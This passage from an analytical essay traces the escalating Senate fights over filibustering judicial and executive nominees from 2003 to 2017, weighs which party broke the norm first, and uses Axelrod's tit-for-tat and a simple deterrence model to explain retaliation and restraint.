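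The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that seven senators from each side were enough to bind both parties. Without its seven signers, the Republican majority fell from 55 votes to 48, too few to overrule the chair even with Cheney's vote. Without their seven, the Democrats and an independent ally fell from 45 votes to 38, three short of the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster.

The agreement didn't define "extraordinary circumstances". According to the excerpt in JURIST's *Memorandum on judicial nominations and filibusters [US Senate]* (2005), each signer was to use "his or her own discretion and judgment". One signer said extreme ideological positions could qualify, while another said attacks on a nominee's ideology could not. Frist complained that the deal would mean very little if the phrase covered someone like Estrada, and he kept the nuclear option "on the table".

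The threat remained credible. The Heritage Foundation's *Legislative Lowdown* (2005) reported that Republican signers John Warner, Lindsey Graham and Mike DeWine had said they would support Frist if Democratic signers joined "casual" filibusters. Their three votes would have raised his support from 48 to 51.

The bargain worked in the short run. Owen, whom Democrats had blocked four times, won cloture by 81 to 18. Brown and Pryor followed, and the Senate confirmed all three. The bargain faced a harder test in January 2006, when some Democrats tried to filibuster Samuel Alito, Bush's nominee to the Supreme Court. Forty-two senators voted against confirming him, one more than the 41 needed to sustain a filibuster, but only 25 voted against ending debate. At least 14 senators therefore voted both to end debate and against confirming him.

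The bargain covered only the 109th Congress, which ended in January 2007, and its text, reproduced in Scoop's *Memorandum Of Understanding On Judicial Nomination*, rested on "mutual trust and confidence" among the signers. The group also shrank. Gerhardt and Painter's *Extraordinary Circumstances* records that DeWine and Lincoln Chafee lost their seats, Warner retired, Ken Salazar joined Obama's cabinet and Robert Byrd died.

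### Move 3: Republicans filibuster Obama's nominees (2009–2013)

President Obama took office in 2009, and for a time Democrats had the 60 votes to end any filibuster by themselves. After they lost that majority, Republicans used the filibuster against his appeals court nominees much as Democrats had used it against Bush's. In 2011 they blocked Goodwin Liu, whose cloture vote failed 52 to 43, and Caitlin Halligan, a D.C. Circuit nominee whose cloture vote failed 54 to 45. Obama renominated Halligan, and they blocked her again in 2013.

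Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, defended his party's filibusters of judicial nominees in the Congressional Record (2013), saying that Democrats had invented the practice and that Republicans were following it "in a much more modest way". That was a fair description for appeals court nominees until the fall of 2013, because Republicans had blocked far fewer than ten.

Republicans went further with some executive posts. In 2011 they blocked Richard Cordray, Obama's choice to run the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, when a cloture vote of 53 to 45 fell short of the 60 needed. Reid, by then the majority leader, said they had no doubts about Cordray and only wanted to weaken the law that had created the bureau. The bureau went more than two years without a confirmed director. Democrats had blocked executive nominees under Bush too, including John Bolton, his choice for ambassador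 to the United Nations. But if Reid was right about the motive, Republicans were now using their power to block a nominee to stop an agency from working as Congress had designed it.

In early 2013 Republicans also held up Obama's nomination of Chuck Hagel, a former Republican senator, as secretary of defense. Reid called it the first filibuster of a defense nominee in history. The Senate eventually voted 71 to 27 to end debate and confirmed Hagel.

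### What the cloture counts measure

Each party has cited statistics to show that the other obstructed more. These are the Congressional Research Service's figures for nominations, added up by presidency:

| President | Cloture sought | Senate ended debate | Motion dropped without a vote | Cloture failed | Failed and not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Clinton (from 1968) | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
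| Clinton | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| George W. Bush | 38 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Obama, to November 20, 2013 | 75 | 28 | 39 | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | **143** | **59** | **56** | **28** | **22** |

The last column counts nominations rather than people, so it includes Owen, Pryor, Brown and Cordray, whom the Senate later confirmed. The figures leave out four Obama nominees for whom cloture failed shortly before the November 2013 rule change and succeeded after it.

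A cloture motion is not the same as a filibuster, for nominations as well as bills. In 2010, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 0 to end debate on Barbara Keenan, an appeals court nominee, and then confirmed her 99 to 0.

Dick Durbin, a Democratic leader, told the Senate that 68 nominees had faced filibusters before Obama and 79 under him (Congressional Record, 2017). He was counting nominations on which anyone had sought cloture and calling them filibusters. His figure for Obama adds four nominations that the Congressional Research Service left out of its count of 75. On more than half of those 75, the cloture motion never came to a vote.

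Reid made a similar claim about trial judges, saying that 23 district court nominees had faced filibusters in the country's history, 20 of them under Obama. The list does have 20 such nominees under Obama, but Democratic leaders dropped the cloture motion on 19 of them without a vote, and the Senate confirmed all 20. The Congressional Research Service suggests that many of the motions that leaders dropped in those years were responses to threats that never materialized or that the two sides settled by negotiation.

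Democrats replied that the delay itself was harmful. According to a Democratic statement in the Congressional Record (2013), Republicans required cloture even for nominees whom the Senate later confirmed unanimously, and at the end of 2009 they denied a vote to ten judicial nominees who were ready for one. The complaint may be fair, but it describes a slower kind of obstruction than the one that ended Estrada's nomination.

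McConnell preferred to cite the Senate's totals for Obama's judges, 215 confirmed and two rejected. Those totals left out executive nominees, delays and the three D.C. Circuit nominees Republicans had just blocked.

The counts become even less useful after 2013. The Pew Research Center (2017) found that 232 nominees had faced at least one cloture vote since 1992. The Congressional Research Service lists only 87 nominations with a cloture vote from 1968 to November 2013, so most of Pew's cases must come from the few years after the minority lost the power to block most nominees. Once a simple majority could end debate, leaders had more reason to file for cloture.

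### Move 4: Democrats threaten to abolish the filibuster on executive nominees (July 2013)

The two parties had begun 2013 with a truce. In January the Senate temporarily cut debate after cloture to eight hours for most executive nominees and two for district judges. According to McConnell, he and Reid also announced that any further change to the rules would follow the regular procedure. Reid said Republicans had promised to let nominations through promptly except in "extraordinary circumstances", the phrase the Gang of Fourteen had used. He accused them of breaking that promise three weeks later by filibustering Hagel.

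In July 2013, Reid threatened to change the rules by simple majority so that executive nominees would get a vote. He was copying Frist's 2005 threat, which had concerned judicial nominees. Reid excluded those, saying on television on July 14, "We're not touching judges."

The threat was again enough, and the Senate didn't vote on a rule change. By Reid's account, Republicans promised to stop blocking executive nominees, and that year the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end debate on Cordray's nomination and then confirmed him. But this truce had weaker backing than the one in 2005, when fourteen senators who held the deciding votes on both sides had signed a written agreement. By November, McConnell was complaining that Democrats had gone from threatening to change the rules every two years to threatening it every quarter.

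### Move 5: Republicans block three nominees to the D.C. Circuit (fall 2013)

In 2013, Obama nominated three people to fill the three vacancies on the D.C. Circuit, which made up more than a quarter of its seats. The court hears many of the challenges to federal regulations, and Obama depended on regulation for much of his agenda because Republicans controlled the House. On October 31, the Senate voted 55 to 38 to end debate on the first nominee, Patricia Millett, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Majority Cloture for Nominations*. Republicans blocked the other two within three weeks.

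Democrats had used the filibuster to keep Estrada off this court, and Republicans now used it against Obama's nominees. In 2003 Democrats had objected to particular nominees, but McConnell said that the court didn't have enough work to justify more judges, an objection that applied to anyone Obama might choose. He pointed out that Republicans had helped confirm another Obama nominee to the court by 97 to 0 a few months earlier. He also accused Democrats of trying to pack it with judges who would uphold the president's regulations, quoting Senator Chuck Schumer's remark that they would "fill up the DC Circuit one way or another". Reid replied that Republicans had now blocked four of Obama's five nominees to the court, while Democrats had approved four of Bush's six.

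John McCain, a Republican who had been in the Gang of Fourteen, proposed another deal in which Republicans would allow a vote on one of the three nominees and Democrats would leave the filibuster alone. His Republican colleagues rejected it, according to WSHU's *Schumer Says He'll Oppose Gorsuch Nomination, Sets Up Filibuster Showdown With GOP* (2017), an NPR report.

### Move 6: Democrats abolish the 60-vote threshold for most nominees (November 2013)

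On November 21, Reid brought back the failed vote on Millett and raised a point of order that cloture takes a simple majority for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, but Reid appealed and the Senate overturned the ruling, 52 to 48. Three Democrats, Carl Levin, Joe Manchin and Mark Pryor, voted with the Republicans to uphold it. Pryor had signed the 2005 memorandum, as had Mary Landrieu, the other Democratic signer still in the Senate, who voted with Reid.

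McConnell immediately raised his own point of order that cloture on a nomination requires a three-fifths vote, which had been the correct reading of the rule minutes earlier. The presiding officer ruled against him because of the new precedent, and the Senate upheld the ruling 52 to 48. It then voted 55 to 43 to end debate on Millett's nomination. She had also received 55 votes in October, short of the three-fifths then required.

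Reid justified the change by saying that half of all the filibusters of nominees in American history had taken place under Obama, a claim with the same counting problem as Durbin's. He admitted that no one's hands were "entirely clean" and said the new rule would apply equally when Republicans were in power. McConnell accused him of breaking his promise about judges and of breaking the rules to change them. He told the Democrats they would regret it, perhaps "a lot sooner than you think".

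Democrats had now given up their restraint about abolishing filibusters of nominees and carried out the kind of threat Republicans had made in 2005. Frist's plan had concerned judges, while Reid's change also covered executive nominees but exempted the Supreme Court. Chuck Grassley, then the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, warned that this exemption wouldn't last, because changing the rule for some judges effectively changed it for all of them.

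### Move 7: Republicans refuse to consider Merrick Garland (2016)

Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, when Republicans held the Senate majority and Obama had 11 months left in his term. McConnell announced within hours that the Senate would not fill the seat until after the election. Obama nominated Merrick Garland on March 16, but Republicans gave Garland neither a hearing nor a vote.

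A Senate majority doesn't need a filibuster to block a nominee, because it controls the committees and the schedule and can choose not to act. In 2007 and 2008, when Democrats had the majority under President George W. Bush, senators sought cloture on only one nomination, since the majority could keep controversial nominees off the floor.

The Republican majority's refusal to consider any Supreme Court nominee from Obama was still a procedural veto, although the majority held it. The refusal also abandoned a restraint on using that veto. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* describes a longstanding custom, though no clear legal duty, of giving Supreme Court nominees timely consideration. Republicans treated any nominee Obama might send to the Court the way the Senate had often treated lower-court nominees.

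McConnell said the next president should choose the nominee, whichever party won, and that Joe Biden had set this standard when he chaired the Judiciary Committee. Durbin said Republicans were betting on a Republican president. Shortly before the election, McCain promised Republicans would be united against any Supreme Court nominee Hillary Clinton put forward. He partly took this back, but other Republican senators repeated it and went further.

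Obama didn't escalate in return. Some commentators urged him to treat the Senate's silence as consent and seat Garland, or to give Garland a recess appointment, but he did neither. The seat was still empty when Donald Trump became president in January 2017.

### Move 8: Democrats filibuster Neil Gorsuch (2017)

Trump nominated Neil Gorsuch, an appeals court judge. Republicans had 52 seats, enough to confirm him but eight short of cloture. On March 23 Schumer, who now led the Democratic minority, announced that Gorsuch would have to earn 60 votes. If he couldn't, Schumer said, the answer was to change the nominee, not the rules.

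Schumer objected that Gorsuch was outside the mainstream, sided too readily with corporations and had not shown that he would be independent of Trump. Democrats were also angry about the refusal to consider Garland, which Schumer called worse than a filibuster.

Democrats knew that the majority could abolish the veto as soon as they used it, and several told NPR that Schumer's announcement was meant to give him more leverage in negotiations. They offered to allow a vote on Gorsuch if Republicans would preserve the filibuster for the next Supreme Court vacancy, but Republicans immediately refused. Some Democrats were willing to let Gorsuch advance on a second cloture vote or after the Easter recess, but McConnell showed no interest because he wanted him confirmed before the recess. Meanwhile, liberal groups were pressing Democrats to oppose Gorsuch by any means they had.

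On April 6, cloture failed 55 to 45. National Review reported that four Democrats voted to end debate and that McConnell voted no only so he could ask for another vote.

Democrats were filibustering a Supreme Court nominee, as they had filibustered Estrada. Too few of them had been willing to do the same to Alito. Republicans called it the first successful partisan filibuster of a Supreme Court nominee. They considered the Fortas case different because senators of both parties had opposed him.

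### Move 9: Republicans abolish the threshold for the Supreme Court (April 2017)

McConnell followed Reid's method the same day. He raised a point of order that the 2013 precedent already covered all nominations. As Heitshusen recounts, the presiding officer ruled that it did not extend to the Supreme Court, and the Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn that ruling. Every Republican voted for the change, including McCain, Graham and Susan Collins, the last three members of the Gang of Fourteen still in the Senate.

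The second cloture vote was also 55 to 45, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2017), but ending debate now required only a simple majority. Michael Bennet, a Democrat from Gorsuch's home state of Colorado, had voted to end debate under the old threshold but voted against it under the new one. The Senate confirmed Gorsuch the next day by 54 to 45.

McConnell argued that the nominees of Democratic and Republican presidents should be held to the same standard. John Cornyn, his deputy, said the Senate had returned to how it treated judges before 2001. On that view, the change restored a norm that Democrats had broken. Schumer answered that Republicans had other choices and were responsible for changing the rule.

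McConnell's change ended the filibuster for Supreme Court nominations, the only nominations Reid had exempted from his own change. It left the threshold for legislation in place. McConnell said he had no interest in lowering that threshold, and Schumer told the Senate that he took McConnell at his word.

The table lists the nine moves but omits the Gang of Fourteen's bargain, which suspended both the filibusters and the threat to abolish them.

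| Move | Kind of move | What it copied | Where it went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Democrats filibuster Bush's appeals court nominees, 2003–2004 | Use of the veto | The filibuster of Fortas in 1968 | Ten nominees in two years |
| 2. Frist threatens the nuclear option, 2005 | Threat to abolish | No earlier move over nominations | Put the judicial filibuster itself at risk |
| 3. Republicans filibuster Obama's nominees, 2009–2013 | Use of the veto | Move 1, against fewer appeals court nominees | Kept a new agency without a confirmed head and held up a defense secretary |
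| 4. Reid threatens the nuclear option, July 2013 | Threat to abolish | Move 2 | Aimed at executive nominees |
| 5. Republicans block three D.C. Circuit nominees, fall 2013 | Use of the veto | Move 1, on the same court as Estrada | Objected to filling the seats at all |
| 6. Democrats lower the threshold for most nominees, November 2013 | Abolition | Carried out the threat in move 2 | Added executive nominees but spared the Supreme Court |
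| 7. Republicans refuse to consider Garland, 2016 | Use of a veto held by the majority | Earlier refusals to act on lower-court nominees | Applied to a Supreme Court seat and to any Obama nominee |
| 8. Democrats filibuster Gorsuch, 2017 | Use of the veto | Move 1 and the failed attempt against Alito | Denied cloture to a Supreme Court nominee on nearly a party-line vote |
| 9. Republicans lower the threshold for the Supreme Court, April 2017 | Abolition | Move 6, by the same method | Removed the last exception for nominees |

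## Who broke the norm first, and whether both parties did so equally

Democrats broke the norm first if the account begins in 2003, but they have never accepted that starting point. They argue that Republicans had blocked President Clinton's judges by other means for years and had filibustered Abe Fortas in 1968. Republicans answer that the Senate had a settled norm against filibustering judges until Democrats broke it by filibustering Miguel Estrada.

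### Was there a norm to break?

The Senate extended its cloture rule to nominations in 1949. From then until the start of 2003, it confirmed more than 2,000 lower federal court judges and held cloture votes on only eleven lower-court nominations, according to *What Senate Democrats Blew Up in 2003*, by the conservative commentator at Confirmation Tales. The commentator argues that most of the eleven never faced a serious filibuster. Six won cloture with 85 votes or more. Democrats voted down cloture on a seventh, Brian Stewart, solely to protest that he, a friend of the Republican committee chairman, was moving ahead of other nominees. The Senate later confirmed him by 93 to 5.

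The table shows the other four, the three Supreme Court nominations that came to a cloture vote, and two of the lopsided votes. Those two were on Richard Paez and Marsha Berzon, Clinton's nominees to the appeals court for the western states.

| Nominee | Post | Year | Vote to end debate | Vote to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe Fortas | Chief justice | 1968 | 45–43, failed | None |
| William Rehnquist | Supreme Court | 1971 | 52–42, failed | 68–26 |
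| Stephen Breyer | Appeals court | 1980 | 68 in favor | 80–10 |
| J. Harvie Wilkinson | Appeals court | 1984 | Failed by three votes, then 65–32 | 58–39 |
| Sidney Fitzwater | District court | 1986 | 64–33 | 52–42 |
| William Rehnquist | Chief justice | 1986 | 68–31 | 65–33 |
| Edward Carnes | Appeals court | 1992 | 66–30 | 62–36 |
| Richard Paez | Appeals court | 2000 | 85–14 | 59–39 |
| Marsha Berzon | Appeals court | 2000 | 86–13 | 64–34 |

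The rarity of judicial filibusters doesn't by itself prove that senators felt bound by a norm, because they may have had little need to filibuster. A party with a Senate majority can leave a nominee in committee, as Republicans could from 1995 to 2000. According to Brookings' *Estrada Caught in Poisonous War Based on Ideology*, the "crunch" comes when the president's party also controls the Senate. But that had happened before 2003, with Democrats in the minority for the first six years of Ronald Reagan's presidency and Republicans for the first two of Bill Clinton's. Both minorities had more than the 41 votes needed to sustain a filibuster, and neither used them to defeat a judicial nominee.

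The split votes are stronger evidence. Seven senators voted to end debate on Wilkinson and then voted against confirming him, and eight did the same with Fitzwater. Either group could have blocked its nominee by voting against cloture. In 1971, Rehnquist's opponents defeated cloture but still agreed to a final vote that same day. The Senate confirmed Clarence Thomas to the Supreme Court 52 to 48 in 1991 after a bitter fight, and none of the 48 forced a cloture vote. The Volokh Conspiracy adds that the Senate defeated three other nominees, Clement Haynsworth, Harrold Carswell and Robert Bork, in ordinary floor votes without any attempt at a filibuster.

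A narrow norm kept parties from organizing to defeat a judge by filibuster, but it didn't stop individual senators from trying. Frist was one of the 14 who voted against ending debate on Paez, as Democrats reminded him in 2005. But at least 24 senators who opposed Paez voted to end debate. Brookings was about right to call the Estrada filibuster "not unprecedented" but "highly unusual and extreme by Senate convention".

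### Nominees who never reached a vote

Counts of cloture votes leave out nominees whom a committee chairman ignored. The Democratic case centers on Clinton nominees who got no hearing or waited years for a vote, such as Richard Paez, who waited four years.

Both parties have slowed the confirmation of appeals court judges. Whittington (2017), in *Partisanship, Norms and Federal Judicial Appointments*, finds that the Senate once confirmed nearly all appeals court nominees, whichever party controlled it. In the summer of 1991, a Democratic Senate sharply slowed the confirmation of President George H.W. Bush's nominees with more than a year left in his term, which the Democratic Senate under Reagan had not done at a comparable point. Republicans won the Senate in 1994 and slowed Clinton's confirmations in the same way a year before he ran for reelection. In 2001, a newly Democratic Senate was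 unusually obstructive at the start of George W. Bush's term, when presidents had traditionally had their nominees confirmed easily.

According to Whittington, appeals court nominees have had little better than an even chance of confirmation since the late 1990s. He dates the worst of the decline to the aftermath of the Monica Lewinsky scandal and Clinton's impeachment. Even Senates controlled by the president's own party have struggled to confirm nominees since 1998. Presidents also contributed to the low rate. Clinton sent an unprecedented number of nominees to a hostile Senate during an election year and after the election, when most had no chance.

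In 2003, Democrats broke the norm against using a party filibuster to defeat judicial nominees. By then, the broader expectation that a president's appeals court nominees would get a vote had been weakening for twelve years. Democrats took the first step in weakening it, and Republicans then went further.

### What the Fortas filibuster was a precedent for

Abe Fortas was already a justice when President Lyndon Johnson tried to make him chief justice. Roll Call's *Ghost of Abe Fortas Hangs Over Discussion of Judicial Filibusters* (2004) recounts that cloture failed after five days of debate, with 59 votes needed, and that Fortas withdrew the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *The Republicans’ Filibuster Lie* calls this the "first salvo" in a war over judges that has lasted since. The Senate rejected only one Supreme Court nominee from 1897 to 1968, but six nominees failed from 1968 to 2005.

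Republicans argued that the Fortas filibuster didn't count as a precedent because it wasn't partisan, since 19 Democrats had joined 24 Republicans in voting against cloture, and because Fortas may have lacked a majority anyway. Senator John Cornyn, in *The Need for Filibuster Reform* (2003), therefore called Estrada the first judicial nominee in American history whom the Senate had failed to confirm despite majority support.

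Nobody knows whether Fortas had a majority. Only 88 senators voted on cloture, and the History News Network notes that some who voted against it said they supported him. A FindLaw column cites a September 1968 *New York Times* report that informal polls showed a majority of senators favored confirming him. The cloture vote came more than two weeks later, and some may have changed their minds.

Whether Democrats did something new in 2003 depends on what counts as a precedent. Chafetz (2017), in *Unprecedented?*, argues that precedents are "made, not found," because calling one act a precedent for another means choosing which features matter. If Fortas was filibustered, Democrats had a precedent for filibustering a judicial nominee, but not for one party organizing a filibuster against a nominee with clear majority support. Chafetz traces the recent fights through two histories, one of obstruction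 in Congress and one of confirmations, and the same event can look normal in one and novel in the other.

The Fortas case could also serve as a precedent for the Senate's refusal to consider Merrick Garland in 2016. Johnson was about to leave office, and *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* notes that observers at the time suspected the leading Republican opponent of wanting to save the seat for Richard Nixon. Described this way, the case helps Republicans, although they had argued from 2003 to 2005 that it didn't count as a precedent.

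Some descriptions are still better than others. *Practice Makes Precedent* (2017), a reply to Chafetz by the legal scholar Michael Gerhardt, argues that an account of the past must fit facts that anyone can check. For example, Gerhardt disputes Chafetz's statement that President Obama's popularity was falling when he nominated Garland. He also thinks people make too much of the word "unprecedented", since the first presidential veto and the first rejection of a Supreme Court nominee were not wrong just because they had no precedent.

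Politicians still care who broke the norm first because an earlier breach by the other side gives them an excuse. Mark Tushnet observed that each side typically says the other breached the shared understanding first. Each can then claim that the understanding had already ended, so its own breach did no harm. The table shows how the party blamed changes with the starting point.

| Starting point | Apparent first offender | The usual answer |
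|---|---|---|
| Fortas, 1968 | Republicans, with southern Democrats | Both parties opposed him |
| Bork, 1987 | Democrats | He got a floor vote and lost it |
| The slowdown of 1991 | Democrats | They were a majority, and no filibuster was involved |
| Clinton's stalled nominees | Republicans | Democrats had done the same to Bush's father |
| Estrada, 2003 | Democrats | Republicans had stalled Clinton's nominees |
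| Garland, 2016 | Republicans | Democrats had been filibustering judges since 2003 |

### Reciprocal but not symmetrical

*Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* argues that hardball was "reciprocal but not symmetrical" from the mid-1990s, when Newt Gingrich led Republicans to control of the House, to the end of the Obama administration. Both parties played it in those years, but Republicans played much more of it.

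The essay's main evidence is a long list of episodes across many areas of government. The Republican entries include the shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, Clinton's impeachment, 1,052 subpoenas from one House committee chairman, repeated threats to let the government default on its debt, and the refusal to consider Garland's nomination. The shorter Democratic list includes the filibusters of 2003, Obama's recess appointments, and the 2013 rule change.

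A more telling argument is that Republicans used methods Democrats had pioneered, such as pro forma sessions and changing the filibuster by simple majority, but Democrats, as of 2018, had not copied several of the Republicans' methods. Democrats had not credibly threatened a default, passed laws likely to keep Republicans from voting, or fired a Senate parliamentarian of their own choosing over unwelcome rulings, as Republicans did in 2001.

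Fishkin and Pozen offer several causes:

- **Primaries.** From 1996 to 2010, 27 of 39 contested primary challenges to sitting members of Congress were on the Republican side, and more than a dozen Tea Party challengers then unseated Republicans between 2010 and 2014. A Republican who compromised had more to fear from his own party.
- **Donors and media.** Republicans had wealthy groups with a broad ideological program and a more insular set of news outlets. Democrats depended on a coalition of groups with separate aims.
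- **Views of government.** A shutdown costs less to a party that wants the government to do less.
- **Views of the Constitution.** Many conservatives believe that judges and politicians abandoned the true Constitution long ago, and so they have less reason to respect the conventions that grew up since.
- **Fear.** Some conservative voices described elections as a last chance to save the country, which makes restraint look foolish.

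They concede that appeals court nominations are one of the areas where the balance is "more even", and they see an "unmistakable tit-for-tat pattern" in judicial nominations that goes back before the mid-1990s. Their case for asymmetry rests mainly on other fields, so it does little to show who is to blame for the end of the judicial filibuster.

Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, agrees with Fishkin and Pozen that Republicans had increasingly played hardball but doubts that they had outpaced Democrats. He says that congressional Democrats shut down the government nine times under Reagan and the first President Bush, by the standard that blames Republicans for the later shutdowns. He adds examples he says Fishkin and Pozen's essay omitted, chiefly Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, and suggests that Democrats may even have played more hardball than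 Republicans. He also argues that the policies on the essay's own list of Democratic hardball were arguably more significant than any Republicans had pursued that way, though he considers the blocking of Garland the strongest counterexample. Obama's party used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster to amend his health law, which reorganized nearly a fifth of the economy, and his immigration program protected a great many people without a vote in Congress. Obama's supporters called such moves a response to obstruction, but Bernstein replies that "hardball in response to hardball is still hardball". He also notes that the analysts Fishkin and Pozen cite for a consensus about Republicans are themselves on the left.

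In their rejoinder, Fishkin and Pozen accuse Bernstein of confusing reciprocity with symmetry. They argue that a fight needs two sides, but both need not fight equally hard. They also compare the two parties' conduct in December 2018. Outgoing Republican legislators in Wisconsin and Michigan passed bills to strip powers from newly elected Democratic governors, and hardly any national Republicans objected. When New Jersey Democrats proposed a redistricting plan that critics called a gerrymander, leading Democrats and liberal groups attacked it and the legislators backed down. Michigan's outgoing Republican governor did veto some of the most contentious bills, so restraint wasn't confined to one party.

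Their logical point is right, and Bernstein's shutdowns mostly fall outside the period they chose. But they admit that a longer history might show the parties taking turns as the more aggressive side. The asymmetry looks real for shutdowns and debt limits in those two decades, though it is much weaker for judges.

### Why counting does not settle it

Counts of cloture attempts make Republicans look worse under Obama and Democrats look worse under Trump. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* cites a calculation that leaders sought cloture on fewer than one judicial nominee a year in the four decades before Obama and on more than seven a year from 2009 to 2013. But the Cato Institute reports that nearly 80 percent of Trump's judicial nominees faced cloture votes, against about 3 percent of Obama's, and Jipping (2021), in *Judicial Appointments During the 116th Congress*, found that 57.4 percent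 of the cloture votes ever held on federal judges took place in Trump's first term. By Trump's time, though, a simple majority could end debate, so a minority that forced these votes could delay a judge but no longer block one.

Anyone can choose examples that favor their own side. *Comments on McGahn "A Brief History of Judicial Appointments"* makes this complaint about an article by Trump's first White House counsel, which blames Democrats more than Republicans and argues mainly from individual cases. Examples are also hard to compare. Bernstein asks whether blocking Garland was worse than blocking Estrada because the Supreme Court matters more, or whether blocking Estrada was worse because it came first and weakened the norm that might have protected Garland. Cornyn rejected proportions, replying "Who cares about the denominator?" when Democrats pointed out that they had filibustered six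 of Bush's nominees while the Senate confirmed 168.

Better evidence would compare how often the Senate confirmed nominees to the same level of court, at the same stage of a presidency, with the same party in control. Whittington's data come closest to this and show both parties obstructing. For hardball in general, Fishkin and Pozen suggest surveys of Washington insiders and a systematic study of who accuses whom. A stricter method would give readers from both parties a description of each move, with the party names removed, and ask how far the move departed from earlier practice. Whoever wrote the descriptions would still face Chafetz's problem.

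### What tit-for-tat would have looked like

Commentators often call the fight over judges tit-for-tat. The term has an exact meaning in the work of Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran two computer tournaments around 1980. Programs played each other in pairs over many rounds, and in each round both chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earned more points in that round, but two programs that kept cooperating did better than two that kept defecting. Tit-for-tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's last move.

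A player who follows this strategy never escalates, because they answer each defection with only one of their own. They respond only to the opponent's last move, so an opponent who returns to cooperation gets cooperation in the next round.

Senators have followed the part about retaliation and little else. Most of the moves from 2003 to 2017 went further than the one they answered. Senators also retaliated for old grievances. In 2017 Senator Orrin Hatch justified the rule change for Supreme Court nominees by what Democrats had done over the previous thirty years. Senators often could not copy the other side's move exactly, because a majority cannot answer a filibuster with a filibuster. It has to choose another response that it considers equal, which the other side may see as far worse.

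Two parties that faithfully follow Axelrod's strategy could also end up in an endless feud after just one misunderstanding. This could happen if both are holding back, but Party B mistakes something Party A did, perhaps a slow confirmation, for a deliberate attack.

| Round | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back, but believes that A attacked |
| 2 | Holds back, as B did | Attacks, to answer round 1 |
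| 3 | Attacks, to answer round 2 | Holds back, as A did |
| 4 | Holds back, as B did | Attacks, to answer round 3 |

Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat forever. If either party makes the same mistake again, both will attack in every round. Party A dates the feud from round 2 and Party B from round 1, and each sincerely believes that it has only retaliated. In the Senate, though, some of the disagreement about who started it is surely self-serving.

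Retaliation escalates if each party slightly overestimates the severity of the other's offenses. Suppose each perceives every offense as 25 percent more severe than the other intended, and responds with what it considers equal severity. The eighth response will be about six times as severe as the original offense. Axelrod recognized this danger and suggested that retaliating at nine-tenths strength might work better than retaliating in full. With a 25 percent bias, even that would escalate, and each party would have to return less than four-fifths of the severity it perceived for the retaliation to die down.

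This is relevant to advice that liberal law professors have given Democrats. One theory is that Republicans kept playing hardball because Democrats punished it too weakly, so firmer retaliation would get them to negotiate. Another is that retaliation leads to more retaliation. Fishkin and Pozen think the record gives some support to the second theory. The fight over nominations fits it well, since each side retaliated and the other didn't back down for long.

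### The forecast of 2018 and the conduct of 2025 and 2026

*Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* predicted that Democrats might become more aggressive but would not keep pace with Republicans, unless the party system changed fundamentally. One of its examples was that Democrats had not impeached a president in the period it studied, but House Democrats then impeached Trump in 2019 and again in 2021.

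Redistricting only partly fits the prediction. Texas Republicans moved first in 2025, seeking up to five more House seats. California's Democrats responded with a map designed to gain them about five, and voters approved it that November. Of the episodes in this history, California's response is the closest to Axelrod's strategy, because it matched the Texas move in size and was temporary. The state's independent commission is to draw the map again after the 2030 census.

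The exchange spread to other states. Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina had redrawn their maps before California voted, and in January 2026 Virginia's Democratic legislature approved a constitutional amendment, subject to a referendum, that would let it redraw the state's map too. Some politicians in both parties refused to join in. Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate voted down a new map in December 2025 despite pressure from Trump, and the Democratic president of Maryland's Senate declined to take up redistricting. Republicans dispute that Texas was the first offender, and point to the lopsided map that Illinois Democrats drew in 2021.

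In Congress, Democrats were more aggressive than Fishkin and Pozen's essay would lead one to expect. In the fall of 2025, Senate Democrats withheld the votes needed to fund the government unless Republicans extended expiring health insurance subsidies. The shutdown lasted 43 days, compared with three days for the one Democrats forced in 2018. Fishkin and Pozen judge shutdowns by which side is demanding a change to the existing terms. By that test Democrats were playing hardball, although they could reply that letting the subsidies lapse was itself a change.

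Democrats also refused quick votes on nearly all of Trump's executive nominees in 2025, and Republicans responded by using the nuclear option to allow group confirmations. But Republicans kept the legislative filibuster and the blue slip for trial judges despite heavy pressure from Trump.

The gap between the parties in Congress therefore looks narrower than it did in 2018. This is consistent with Fishkin and Pozen's forecast, since they expected Trump to provoke Democrats into more hardball for a while and the old pattern to return after him. The forecast can't be fairly tested until Trump has left office.

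## Why rivals restrain themselves, worked through with numbers

Axelrod's programs could punish a defection in one round and cooperate again in the next. A Senate minority that loses the filibuster has to wait until it governs to retaliate, and then it can pass its own program by simple majority. The usual explanation for why majorities leave the filibuster alone is deterrence, meaning that they hold back because they fear what their rivals could do to them later.

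This kind of deterrence requires the future loss to outweigh the immediate gain, but it can work even without good will. A small model can show when the loss is large enough.

### When abolishing the veto pays

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are hypothetical. Two parties compete for control of the Senate over an endless series of periods, each of which could be a two-year Congress. Whichever party has the majority can abolish the veto, and abolition is permanent. Four quantities matter:

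- *g* is what a party gains in each period when it governs without the veto.
- *l* is what a party loses in each period when its rival governs without the veto.
- *p* is the party's chance of holding the majority in each later period.
- *d* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the party values the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90 percent of the same gain today, and a gain in the period after that is worth 81 percent.

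Lasting mutual restraint counts as zero, and everything else is better or worse than that. For a party that has the majority today, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Abolishing the veto brings *g* immediately.
2. In each later period the party can expect *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*, since it sometimes governs and sometimes doesn't.
3. With discounting, all the later periods together count for *d* / (1 − *d*) times as much as one period. At *d* = 0.9 that is nine times.
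4. Abolition is therefore worth *g* + *d* / (1 − *d*) × [*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*].
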